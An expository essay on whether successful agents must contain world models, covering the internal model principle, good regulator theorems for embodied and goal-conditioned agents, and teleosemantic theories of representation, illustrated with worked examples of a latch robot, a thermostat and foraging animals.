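Control engineers have their own version of the idea, the *internal model principle*. Suppose a controller must keep a room at 20 degrees while a steady draught cools it by 2 degrees a minute. Each minute, a simple controller warms the room by 1 degree for every degree it is below 20. The room settles at 18, where the heating balances the draught. It can't get back to 20 because the controller would add no heat at that temperature. A somewhat stronger response would narrow the gap but not close it.

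The remedy is an *integrator*, a memory that keeps a running total of past errors. Let e be how many degrees the room is below 20, and m the running total. Each minute the controller warms the room by 2e + m degrees, then adds e to m.

| Minute | Temperature | Error e | Running total m | Heating, 2e + m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

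From minute 2 on, the error is zero, so the running total stays at 2 and supplies exactly the heat that the draught removes. With these settings, the total matches any constant draught within two minutes, even though the controller has no draught sensor.

Any controller that holds the room at exactly 20 needs something like this. The error is then zero however strong the draught is, so the error can't determine how much heat to add. The right amount has to come from a state inside the controller that differs for different draughts. If the draught rose and fell in a fixed rhythm, the controller would have to be able to generate the same rhythm itself.

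Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out what the general theorem assumes. One system models another if there is a map μ from all the states of the second onto all the states of the first that respects how both change. If f takes the modelled system to its next state and g does the same for the model, then

μ(f(x)) = g(μ(x)).

In the example, μ takes the combined state "draught 2, room at 20, total 2" to "total 2". Both sides of the equation give "total 2", since nothing changes.

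The derivation requires four assumptions. First, the controller does not affect the disturbance, and it senses the whole state of what it controls, here the room. Second, from any starting point, the system eventually reaches its target states and stays there. Third, from then on, the controller's internal changes no longer depend on what it senses. These three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. Showing that it models the environment requires the fourth assumption, that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues consider the third assumption strong and the fourth hard to motivate. If the draught fluctuated at random and the target were anything between 19 and 21 degrees, a controller might have to keep reacting to the room, which would violate the third assumption.

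The definition also allows trivial models. A clock in a room counts as a model of the combined system of clock and room, even if neither affects the other.

The Bayesian interpretation uses the map μ in reverse. For each state of the controller, we can treat the set of system states that μ sends to it as what the controller believes to be possible. A total of 2 amounts to the belief that the draught is 2 degrees a minute. Baltieri and colleagues prove that these beliefs change as they should under Bayesian filtering, a method of updating beliefs about a changing hidden state as observations come in. Their version uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. The filtering is odd, though, because the observations make no difference to the beliefs. In the example, the controller finds out about the draught during the first two minutes, while the room is off target, and the theorem applies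 only from then on, when the total already matches the draught.

### Reading beliefs off a successful agent

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, get rid of the extra assumptions by changing what it means to have a model. They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent has a function r from its internal state to an action, and a function u from its internal state and a sensor reading to its next internal state. The environment has a function e from its own state and the agent's action to its next state and a sensor reading. If the agent is in state x and the environment in state y, one tick takes the pair to

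(u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

The *good set* contains the pairs of agent and environment states that count as acceptable. A *regulating set* is a non-empty subset of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. An agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

Suppose the latch robot faces a door that is alternately open for two ticks and closed for two, with states O1, O2, C1 and C2. At each tick the sensor reports the door's new position and the latch copies the report. The robot tries to drive through when the latch is at 1 and waits when it is at 0, so the good set contains every combination of latch and door states except those with the latch at 1 and the door closed. The combinations in which the latch matches the door's position form a regulating set R, since a latch that matches at one tick also matches at the next.

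Virgo and colleagues use R to assign a set of environment states to each state of the agent:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

Here ψ(1) is {O1, O2} and ψ(0) is {C1, C2}. An observer can treat ψ(x) as what the robot believes in state x, provided that the beliefs change sensibly. Suppose the latch is at 1, so the robot "believes" the door is in O1 or O2. One tick later the door must be in O2 or C1, and a reading of "open" rules out C1. The latch stays at 1, so the robot's belief is still {O1, O2}. This is vaguer than it could be, but Virgo and colleagues let agents forget, and require only that the new set include every state that correct reasoning does not rule out.

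According to their theorem, an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it in this way and, in every internal state, everything it believes possible is acceptable. The proof matches each condition on R to a condition on the beliefs. The system never leaves R if and only if the beliefs update consistently. R is non-empty if and only if at least one internal state has a non-empty belief, and R lies inside the good set if and only if the beliefs satisfy the goals. The beliefs are about the environment even when the good set concerns only the agent's own states, such as its body temperature.

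This is close to situated-automata theory. ψ(x) is the set of environment states compatible with the internal state x. Rosenschein defined what a machine knows in the same way, except that he used the list of possible states where the theorem uses R. The theorem therefore restates "this agent will always succeed from these starting points" as "in each of its states, what the agent knows implies that things are fine". The restatement is correct, but it doesn't require anything of successful agents beyond success.

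It also depends on the choice of regulating set. In the example, the whole good set is a regulating set too, because a latch that wrongly starts at 0 causes no harm and corrects itself at the next tick. With this larger set, ψ(0) contains all four states of the door, so the same 0 in the same robot means "the door could be in any state" instead of "the door is closed". Virgo and colleagues emphasize that the observer chooses the regulating set, the goal and the agent's boundary. In their view, the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, although the patterns in the system's behaviour that make an interpretation possible are real.

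The beliefs may also be trivial. A doorstop has one state and no sensor, yet it holds a door open. By the theorem, it has a model of its environment, in which it always believes that the system is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues accept this, but don't think we need to take such an interpretation seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. They give a similar account of the many simple robots and simulated creatures that perform tasks with apparently no model. By the theorem these agents do have a model, but it may be trivial. So good regulation alone doesn't require an agent's states to vary with the world.

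### Finding out what an agent knows by giving it orders

Richens and colleagues study agents that must achieve a wide range of goals on request, which is much more demanding than regulation. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees the current one, and that every state can be reached from every other. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. A *world model* is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

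An agent is *goal-conditioned* if its policy maps a goal and the history so far to an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

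Suppose pushing a certain stiff door opens it with probability p, and an experimenter who doesn't know p can only give the robot orders and watch its first move. The experimenter gives an either-or order:

- Beep first, and then push the closed door 50 times, so that it opens at most k times.
- Or flash your light first, and then push the closed door 50 times, so that it opens more than k times.

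The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier option. If k is 0, it should almost certainly flash, and if k is 50, it should beep. The experimenter repeats the order with increasing values of k, starting afresh each time, and notes the value at which the robot switches from flashing to beeping.

If p is 0.5, the chance of at most 24 openings is 44%, and the chance of at most 25 is 56%. A robot with a failure rate of zero therefore switches at k = 25, and the experimenter estimates p as 25/50. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option as long as it is at least half as likely as the better one, so it could switch anywhere from 23 to 27, which gives estimates from 0.46 to 0.54.

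Each push adds two subgoals, one for pushing the closed door and one for the result. With the opening beep or flash, 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101. Richens and colleagues prove that for an agent that is competent up to depth n, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

With p = 0.5 and n = 101, the error bound is √(0.5/100) ≈ 0.07 for a failure rate of zero and √(0.5/50) = 0.1 for a failure rate of 0.5. The actual errors in the example are smaller because the proof uses a general inequality that isn't tight here.

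Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that fails up to 99% as often as the definition allows (δ = 0.99) still meets the bound of 0.07 if it is competent up to depth 10,001. But the bound is of little use for rare events. If p is 0.01, the maximum error at depth 101 with no failures is 0.014, which is larger than p.

The result doesn't extend to *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal, but not how likely that is. The robot should push the door rather than pull it whether the chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal myopic agent places no limits on any single transition probability. An agent's policy for longer goals does, because the experimenter can use those goals to compare the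 unknown probability with a graded series of alternatives, one for each value of k.

They also tested a simpler version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With queries up to depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for the agents with the least experience and 0.032 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the procedure still worked. Because these agents had been built to estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model but doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

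### Agents that toss coins or see nothing

The theorem assumes that the agent has a deterministic policy and fully observes its environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If an agent may act at random, the theorem must assume that its failure rate is below 0.5. Otherwise the agent could answer every either-or order by tossing a coin, and its answers wouldn't depend on p. The probabilities of the two options add up to 1, so a coin toss succeeds exactly half the time. That is at least half as often as the best agent succeeds, so the failure rate on these orders is at most 0.5. Cifuentes proves a somewhat weaker bound for failure rates below 0.5. With p = 0.5, 50 pushes and no failures, the maximum error is about 0.11 instead of 0.07.

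Cifuentes also shows that simpler orders are enough. The original orders are enormous when written out, since "exactly 25 openings in 50 pushes" covers about 126 trillion different sequences. Each new order offers a choice between two sequences, such as several openings in a row or several failures in a row. If a door opens with probability 0.8, an optimal robot will bet on seven openings in a row over a single failure, but not on eight.

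As Cifuentes points out, the extension to partial observability is strange because it holds even if every state of the environment looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can still achieve these goals by moving at random, since there is no time limit and it will eventually reach the door and push it. Its only real decision is its first move, for which it needs to know p. It may then achieve the goal without being able to know that it has.

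This depends heavily on how the goals are set. If the goals concerned the agent's observations instead of the real states of the environment, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing the environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false. The blind agent shows a limit of the result, since it has an accurate world model in the required sense but its internal state contains no information about where it is.

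### Tracking a state and knowing a law

The theorems are about two kinds of match between an agent and its environment. A robot can track the current state of its environment, as the latch tracks the door, or it can be suited to the laws by which the environment changes, such as the probability that a push will open the door.

| Theorem | What matches the environment | State or law |
|---|---|---|
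| Conant and Ashby | the regulator's actions | current state |
| Wentworth | the contents of a minimal memory | current state |
| Internal model principle | the controller's state and how it changes | both |
| Virgo and colleagues | sets that an observer assigns to the agent's states | current state, with the law supplied by the observer |
| Richens and colleagues | the policy as a whole | law |

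The integrator shows both kinds. Its value equals the strength of the draught, and its rule of staying constant when there is no error matches the draught's constant strength.

The original latch robot has only the first kind. It knows whether the door is open but has no information about how the door will respond to a push. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the agent is given the current state, so it has only the law left to discover. Like a door's fixed closing time, that law doesn't vary within one environment, so a policy can be correlated with it only across environments with different laws. This correlation is between environments and whole agents, and it can exist without any change in an individual agent's internal state.

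A complete set of transition probabilities may not determine whether the door sets the latch or the latch moves the door. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal for every goal in its present environment without knowing which of two such variables influences the other. It would need to know this to cope with changes to the environment.

### From an extracted model to a representation

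Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents contain world models. This does not imply that something inside the agent represents the world.

The experimenter works out p from how the robot would respond to up to 50 different orders, because no single response gives the value. Suppose a designer calculates the right first move for each order and stores the moves in a table for one robot to look up. Another robot stores the number 0.5 and calculates its first move from that. The two have the same policy, so the extraction gives the same result for both, but only the second has a component whose value is an estimate of p. Similarly, a locksmith can work out the heights of a lock's pins from a key that opens it. The key's shape carries information about the pins, but most people wouldn't say that it represents them.

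Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. Calling it a "world model" doesn't settle the question. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term remains ambiguous and covers everything from learned simulators to policies that contain a model only implicitly.

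Still, the extraction procedure is the same for every competent agent and every environment of the right kind, so it can't itself supply the value of p for a particular door. This addresses Flint's worry that a powerful enough decoder could derive chemistry from a rock. Since the agent's internal workings determine its policy, the information must be somewhere in those workings, but it might be in a memory or spread through fixed wiring. Finding out requires examining the agent's internals, as researchers do when they probe trained networks.

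The procedure assumes that the experimenter already knows what the orders mean, specifically which door each order concerns and which result counts as "open". For the vacuum cleaner that might have learned human psychology, nobody would have settled this beforehand, and the machine might not take orders at all.

### Whether "competence requires it" explains the match

If a robot is one of Richens and colleagues' agents, it couldn't succeed at these goals unless its policy fit the door. So if we know that the robot is competent at them, we can conclude that its policy fits. But this doesn't explain how the robot came to have that policy.

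The proof applies to any agent that meets the standard, whatever its history. An engineer may have measured the door and programmed the robot accordingly, the robot may have learned by pushing the door, or someone may have adjusted the hinges until the door suited a robot with factory settings. A robot could also meet the standard by luck. For a door with p = 0.5, an optimal robot has to make the right first move for each value of k from 0 to 49. A robot that chose each of these moves by tossing a coin when it was built would get all 50 right about once in a thousand trillion times, and the theorem would then apply to its policy on these orders just as it does to the policy the engineer programmed.

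Neither Conant and Ashby's theorem nor that of Richens and colleagues has a premise about building or learning a model. Both establish what a competent agent is like, without describing a process that takes place over time. The wording of both papers tends to obscure this. Conant and Ashby write that successful regulation implies that a model "must have been built", either explicitly or as the regulator was improved, and Richens and colleagues say that a competent agent must have *learned* a model.

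The requirement can still be part of an explanation. If some process reliably produces or retains competent agents and discards the rest, the theorem explains why all the agents we find have policies that fit their environments, however they are built. Richens and colleagues suggest that world models could emerge in training through such a process. An agent that has to reduce its failures across many different tasks must acquire a policy that encodes the environment's laws. This explanation depends on the training, including whether it gives the agent enough varied tasks and makes the agent competent at them.

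## Selection and learning as reasons for a correlation

Suppose a factory wires latches to door sensors at random, tests each robot for a day at a real door, and scraps every robot that misses an open door or hits a closed one. The robots it ships all have latches that match the door. Optics and electronics explain how each latch follows its door, but the shipped robots also have such latches because matching the door helped robots pass the test. If the match had not affected performance, the factory would also have shipped robots whose latches didn't match.

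Philosophers study explanations of this kind under the heading of function. On Larry Wright's analysis, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. But the analysis also counts some effects that aren't functions. If a man grips a live pole and the current stops him letting go, his grip lets the current flow and persists because it does, but letting the current flow isn't the grip's function. Karen Neander therefore ties the functions of organs to natural selection. On her view, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that made selection favour the genes behind them. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because ancestral glands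 did so.

A thing can therefore have a function that it fails to perform, which may help explain error. *Teleosemantics* is the view that a state's content depends on the effects for which selection, or some other optimising process, favoured the state or the system that uses it.

### How a correlation can get control of the wheels

In his 1981 theory, Dretske explained when a signal carries information, but not how that information could affect what an animal does. He addressed that problem in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) introduces it with the example of Fred, who walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. Fred's legs move because nerve impulses make his muscles contract. If biologists can explain the whole movement this way, his belief seems to add nothing to the explanation.

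Dretske replied that "Why did that happen?" can ask for two kinds of cause. Suppose you are at a friend's house on a warm day and the garage door opens. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. The heat is the *triggering cause*. But you would still want to know why anybody connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out in hot weather, or perhaps someone did it as a joke. The reason for the connection is the *structuring cause*, which explains why one event leads to another. In Dretske's example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

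Dretske proposes that a correlation can be part of a structuring cause. An engineer connects the strip to a furnace because its curvature indicates the temperature, but the engineer's beliefs explain much of why the two are connected. Learning can produce such a connection without an engineer. A rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. Before training, several of the rat's internal states already correlate with the light, but none of them makes it press the lever. As the rewards accumulate, one of these states comes to cause pressing, which it would not have done if the food hadn't depended on the light. So the state now causes pressing partly because it indicates the light. In Dretske's words, the state has been "recruited as a cause", and from then on it has the function of indicating the light. If something else triggers the state in the dark, the rat misrepresents its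 surroundings.

The latch robot can learn in the same way. Suppose it has four bits and no fixed connection between them and its wheels. The door is open half the time, and during training the robot drives forward at random moments. If it gets through the door, it adds 1 to the strength of every bit that was at 1. If it hits the door, it subtracts 1 from those strengths.

| Bit | At 1, door open | At 1, door closed | Average change per attempt |
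|---|---|---|---|
| Door latch, right 90% of the time | 0.45 | 0.05 | +0.40 |
| Lamp bit, independent of the door | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bit jammed at 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Perfect door latch, wired backwards | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

After 100 attempts, the door latch has a strength of about 40, the backwards latch has a strength of about −50, and the other two are near zero. If the robot then drives only when the strengths of the bits at 1 add up to a positive number, a 1 on the door latch counts toward driving and a 1 on the backwards latch counts against it. We couldn't determine from mutual information what a 1 on the backwards latch was supposed to mean, but training gives it a use without anybody stipulating one.

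The lamp bit may end up with some strength by luck, typically up to about 7 in either direction. If luck alone gave the bit an influence on the wheels, that influence isn't due to anything the bit indicates, so by Dretske's test it doesn't have the function of indicating the door.

This improves on the earlier account of "it turned because it knew". The immediate cause of the robot's turn is still the 1 in its latch, but the correlation now explains why a 1 in that latch turns the wheels. *The explanatory role of information* (1994) makes the general claim, in terms of mutual information, that correlations between internal states and external conditions causally explain some of a control system's behaviour.

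*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common objection that Dretske had explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how content contributes to each particular act. Once trained, the robot would turn today whatever the history of its connections. But the correlation helps explain why those connections exist, which is also worth knowing.

Lockery and Stich find that Dretske's account fits what neurobiologists know about conditioning, but they think it is a poor model of human belief. One possible reason for doubt is that Fred may never before have believed that there is one beer left behind the mustard, so no earlier reward can have connected that belief with walking to the kitchen. The account would have to apply to the parts Fred builds new beliefs from, and we can learn little about those from the rat.

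### The part that uses the signal

Ruth Millikan starts from how a state is used instead of what causes it. *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle* (Mann and Pain, 2022) describes her basic model, in which a sender produces a signal and a receiver adjusts its behaviour to it. The receiver has some effect to bring about, but its success also depends on a condition it can't observe directly. It does better by following the signal than by behaving the same way regardless. Millikan holds that a full explanation of this improvement has to mention a relation between the signal and the condition, and that the signal represents that condition.

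Sender and receiver must cooperate, and each must have what Millikan calls a *proper function*, an effect that helps to explain why devices of its kind exist. The selection behind a proper function need not involve genes. Mann and Pain point out that a trained rat's earlier lever presses are related to its present ones roughly as ancestors are to descendants. The habit spread at the expense of the rat's other habits because food followed the earlier presses.

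In the latch robot, the sensor circuit is the sender and the wheel control is the receiver. A 1 correlates with an open door, current in the sensor wire and light on a patch of floor, and situated-automata theory gives no way to choose among them. But the wheels get the robot into the next room only if the door is open, however bright the floor is, so a 1 represents an open door.

Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), applies the same analysis to monkeys' alarm calls. A call's meaning depends on how listeners respond to it and on the circumstances in which that response helps them survive. If they dive into the bushes, which is a good response to an eagle, the call means that there is an eagle, and it is false when no eagle is present.

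Millikan's theory also supplies the criterion of normality that situated-automata theory needed to allow for false beliefs. Frequency is a poor criterion. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes, points out that statistically normal causes are too varied, since a red face may come from sunburn, exertion or overheating. For Millikan, normal conditions are those in which a device did whatever explains its survival, even if those conditions were rare. For example, sperm exist because some reached an egg, though very few ever do.

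Her best-known case is a kind of ocean bacterium with internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets point down as well as north, so they lead the bacterium away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface, which is toxic to it. The magnets correlate most closely with the local magnetic field. But swimming where they point helps only if there is less oxygen in that direction, so on Millikan's view they represent the direction of oxygen-poor water. If a researcher holds a bar magnet over the dish and the bacteria swim up and die, their magnets still align with the local field but misrepresent the direction of oxygen-poor water.

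### Correlations that explain success

Shea combines Dretske's interest in information with Millikan's interest in success, and does without her requirement of a sender and a receiver. His theory begins with *task functions*. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- the system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions;
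- some process has stabilised the system's production of the outcome, or somebody designed the system to produce it.

The stabilising process may be natural selection or learning from feedback. It may also be the organism's own persistence, as when an animal keeps finding food partly because earlier meals kept it alive.

The system's internal states will carry information about many things, in the weak sense that they change the probabilities of those things. Shea says a state represents what it correlates with only if the correlation plays an *unmediated* part in explaining how the system achieves its task functions. Suppose an engineer built the latch robot to reach a charger behind the door. Light on the sensor helps to explain why driving when the latch is at 1 gets the robot there, but only because light correlates with an open door. The open door explains the success directly, so the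 1 represents the open door. The correlation doesn't have to be strict, so the 1 can represent an open door even if it is wrong one time in ten.

Shea treats structural matches in the same way. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is at particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. If the rat's brain uses this pattern to plan a route, the relation between the cells represents nearness, but a similar pattern that the rat didn't use would represent nothing. This answers Bickhard's complaint that structural matches are too common to be representations, at least where we can identify how a system uses the match.

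A neuroscientist could list the causes of the rat's movements without mentioning places. Shea thinks something would be missing, because the list wouldn't show why the rat's neural activity produces behaviour that suits its surroundings.

### Fitting the map to the streets

Mutual information is symmetric, so a street map carries exactly as many bits about the streets as the streets carry about the map. Yet the map is about the streets, and not the reverse. Abram Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* explains this difference with a general version of teleosemantics that puts less emphasis on biology, in which a thing means what some process has optimised it to reflect. The map is about the streets because the mapmaker changes the map when the two disagree.

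People can also improve a match by changing the thing represented instead of the representation. If a drawing and a building differ, a surveyor corrects the drawing, whereas a builder working from an architect's drawing corrects the building. The surveyor's drawing may be false, but the architect's is only unfulfilled. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A latch that a sensor sets is like the surveyor's drawing, and a latch that drives the door's motor is like the architect's. Both arrangements may give the same joint probabilities, so the difference depends on whether a process adjusts the latch or the door.

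A thing can adjust to its environment without being optimised to match it. Mud takes the shape of a foot, and sunlight warms a robot's casing, but nothing selects these states for their accuracy. Requiring optimisation therefore excludes Flint's rock and computer case, but not the travelling video camera, whose makers presumably chose its lens and chip for how well they record a scene. On Demski's view, the camera's files are about the cosmos even if the camera has drawn no conclusions from them.

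If the map gets its meaning from the mapmaker's thoughts, we still have to explain what gives those thoughts meaning. Demski traces a chain of this sort, in which an algorithm optimised a language model, people optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised people. The chain can stop at evolution because evolution has no thoughts whose meaning needs explaining.

### A cue that has to earn its keep

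All of these accounts assume that a correlation has made enough difference for selection or learning to retain it. Whether it does depends on what the agent must expend. Suppose an animal can stay put or move to a new patch, which has food half the time. Moving uses 1 unit of energy, and food provides 3.

An animal that always moves gets ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5 on average. One that never moves gets nothing. A third has a sense organ that costs 0.2 to run on each occasion and is right with probability a, whether or not there is food, and it moves only when the organ signals food. It finds food on a fraction a/2 of occasions and moves on half of them, so it gets

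3 × a/2 − 1/2 − 0.2 = 1.5a − 0.7.

| Accuracy of the cue | Information about food | Average gain from following it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.65 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0.80 |

Following the cue is better than always moving only if the cue is more than 80% accurate. A cue that is 70% accurate still carries information, but an animal does better by ignoring it and always moving. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* gives a natural example of a strategy that ignores information. A poisonous animal is protected whether or not a predator is near, but it also makes poison when it doesn't need any.

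If using the cue required no resources, following it would be beneficial above an accuracy of two thirds. Below that, even a signal of "no food" leaves more than a one-in-three chance of food, which is enough here to make moving worthwhile. The animal loses nothing by having such a cue, because it can move anyway. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* reports the general result that free information never lowers fitness, then argues that the resources needed to collect information can outweigh its benefits. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* similarly predicts that organisms will give less reliable cues less weight, sample them for longer, or ignore them.

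Selection also affects how accurate a cue becomes. Suppose the food spent on the sense organ is 0.015/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy, instead of a fixed 0.2. Halving the error rate then doubles the food spent. The net gain is 0.625 at 80% accuracy, 0.70 at 90%, and 0.625 again at 95%. If animals vary in accuracy and pass it on to their offspring, selection will push the average towards 90% and hold it there. An animal with a more accurate organ would find more food but use more than the extra on the organ, so selection also explains why some errors remain.

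Extra information adds least to the gain in food when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy adds 0.15 to the gain, as does going from 90% to 100%, but the second step takes about sixteen times as much information. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds the same pattern in a model of populations in a changing environment, where the marginal value of information is infinite at zero and falls as the total grows.

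In one special case, each bit of information a cue carries increases a lineage's long-run growth by the same factor. *The fitness value of information* considers a population in which everybody faces the same environment in each generation, and only individuals of the right form survive. If two environments are equally likely and there is no cue, a lineage does best in the long run by producing half of each form, so it loses half its members every generation. A perfect cue carries one bit and prevents that loss, which doubles growth per generation, however many offspring the survivors have in each environment. A cue that is right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits and increases growth by 0.53 doublings, or about 44%. The food example has no such rule because staying put isn't fatal and one animal faces many separate occasions.

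The calculation also explains why a correlation can disappear. If food became so common that it was in the new patch four times in five, always moving would bring in 1.4, and so would a perfect cue that used up 0.2. An animal with a less accurate cue that used up the same amount would bring in less than 1.4, so selection would favour animals without the cue.

### Useful states that are often wrong

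Selection favours whatever works, and an objector may say that this has little to do with truth. The food example supports the objector up to a point. A missed meal costs the animal 2, the value of the food less the cost of moving, while a false alarm costs only 1. So it matters which errors a detector makes. Each of these detectors costs 0.2 and is right 80% of the time:

| Detector | Signals when food is there | Signals when it isn't | Average gain |
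|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 100% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Cautious | 60% | 0% | 0.4 |

The eager and cautious detectors carry the same amount of information about food, roughly 0.40 bits. If the eager detector gave a false alarm in half the cases without food, it would be right only 75% of the time but would still yield 0.55, more than the balanced detector.

When missing a predator does far more harm than a false alarm, selection can favor a state that is nearly always wrong. If fleeing lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit and meeting a predator lowers it by 1,000, the animal should flee from any rustle that has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a predator. Suppose one rustle in a hundred is. On Millikan's account the alarm state represents a predator, since fleeing helps only when there is one, so the state misrepresents 99 times in 100. We wouldn't say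 that the animal knows about the predator the one time it is right, so selection can give a state content without making it a source of knowledge.

Even if the objection is right, usefulness still requires some correlation. If the detector's signals were independent of the food, following them would amount to choosing between "move" and "stay" at random, which can't do better on average than always taking the better of the two. A cue that beats every fixed habit must therefore have been correlated with something that mattered. Selection is also more likely to favour accuracy if one state guides many activities. An alarm that works well for fleeing would serve an animal badly if it also used the alarm to decide where to nest.

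Lies are a similar problem for Demski's version. Someone who lies by saying "the sun is green today" hasn't optimised the sentence to fit the sun, but it still means that the sun is green today. Demski answers that we should look at the larger process by which a society keeps its words matched to things. If he called a hose a "wire", somebody would correct him, and the pressure behind such corrections is stronger than any one speaker's intentions.

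### Selection needs something to select

The factory's tests explain why it ships only robots with good latches, but not how any particular robot got one, because random wiring produced the latches before the tests began. The same seems true in nature. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) gives the example of neurons in the visual cortex that have the function of detecting edges because selection favoured them for their causal and informational relations to edges. The neurons must therefore have had some relation to edges before selection favoured them. Similarly, Dretske's rat had its light indicators before it ever saw the lever.

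*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related objection about use. Teleosemantics says what fixes the content of a state in a system that already has the right kind of organised downstream use, so it can't also explain how the first such system arose. The objection is to taking for granted an organisation that uses states, not to natural selection itself.

One reply is that correlations are plentiful, since light, heat and pressure leave traces on nearly everything, as Flint's examples showed. A connection from one of these traces to behaviour that depends on the same condition is rare. Mutation can make such a connection by accident, just as a factory mistake could connect a light sensor to the wheels, and selection can keep it. Physics explains the original correlation, and selection explains why it occurs in so many animals and has a function in them.

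Selection can also help build a detector, as well as choose among finished ones. Suppose a good detector requires 20 connections, each of which can go one of two ways. A random arrangement gets them all right about once in a million tries. But if each correct connection improves performance a little and is kept for the next round, each takes two tries on average, so all 20 take about 40. In that case, selection helps explain how the detector arose, because without it, eighteen correct connections would rarely be in place when the nineteenth was added.

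But this works only if the early steps benefit the animal, and in the food example they don't. A cue with an upkeep of 0.2 that improved gradually from 50% accuracy would be a handicap until it passed 80%. If the cue came from an organ the animal already maintains for some other purpose, it would need no extra upkeep, and the threshold would fall to two thirds. And where food is present only one time in three, always moving brings no net gain, so any cue that beats chance and needs no extra upkeep is worth following from the start. Whether selection can build up a correlation from a slight one therefore depends on the history of the animal and its food.

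Learning can be more direct than selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) contrasts random mutation with machine learning, where training adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces error. A robot could likewise adjust the brightness at which its latch goes to 1, raising it after every bump and lowering it after every missed opening. Its errors then help produce the better setting as well as eliminate worse ones.

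This kind of explanation relies on another correlation, between the learner's rewards or error signals and its real success or failure. The robot learns about doors only because its bumper detects collisions, and if the bumper jams, the robot will learn nothing or learn the wrong thing. The rat likewise has to register that it has eaten. This second correlation also needs explaining. For the rat, the explanation is presumably natural selection, which needs no signal of its own, because an animal that starves leaves no offspring whether or not it registers hunger.

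### What the frog's eye detects

When a small dark thing moves across a frog's field of view, certain cells respond and the frog snaps. *Situated Neural Representations* (Piccinini, 2022) lists three contents that philosophers have given the cells' signal: that there is a fly, that there is something small, dark and moving, and that there is food. Where frogs evolved, the three usually occurred together, so selection for snapping at one was in practice selection for snapping at the others. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts Jerry Fodor's complaint that functions therefore leave content indeterminate.

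The choice of what a frog's signal means affects which events count as mistakes. Suppose somebody rolls a lead pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it. The signal is false if it means "food", but true if it means "something small, dark and moving", in which case the frog was unlucky that the object wasn't food.

Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's perceptual state represents. On Millikan's approach the content is food, because the snapping serves the frog's digestion, which has no use for anything else. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Neander ties a perceptual state's content to whatever in the animal's surroundings is supposed to trigger it. That favours the small, dark, moving thing, since the frog's eye responds to those features. Piccinini holds that content need only be determinate enough for the system's own purposes, and a frog may have no purpose that requires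 a finer distinction.

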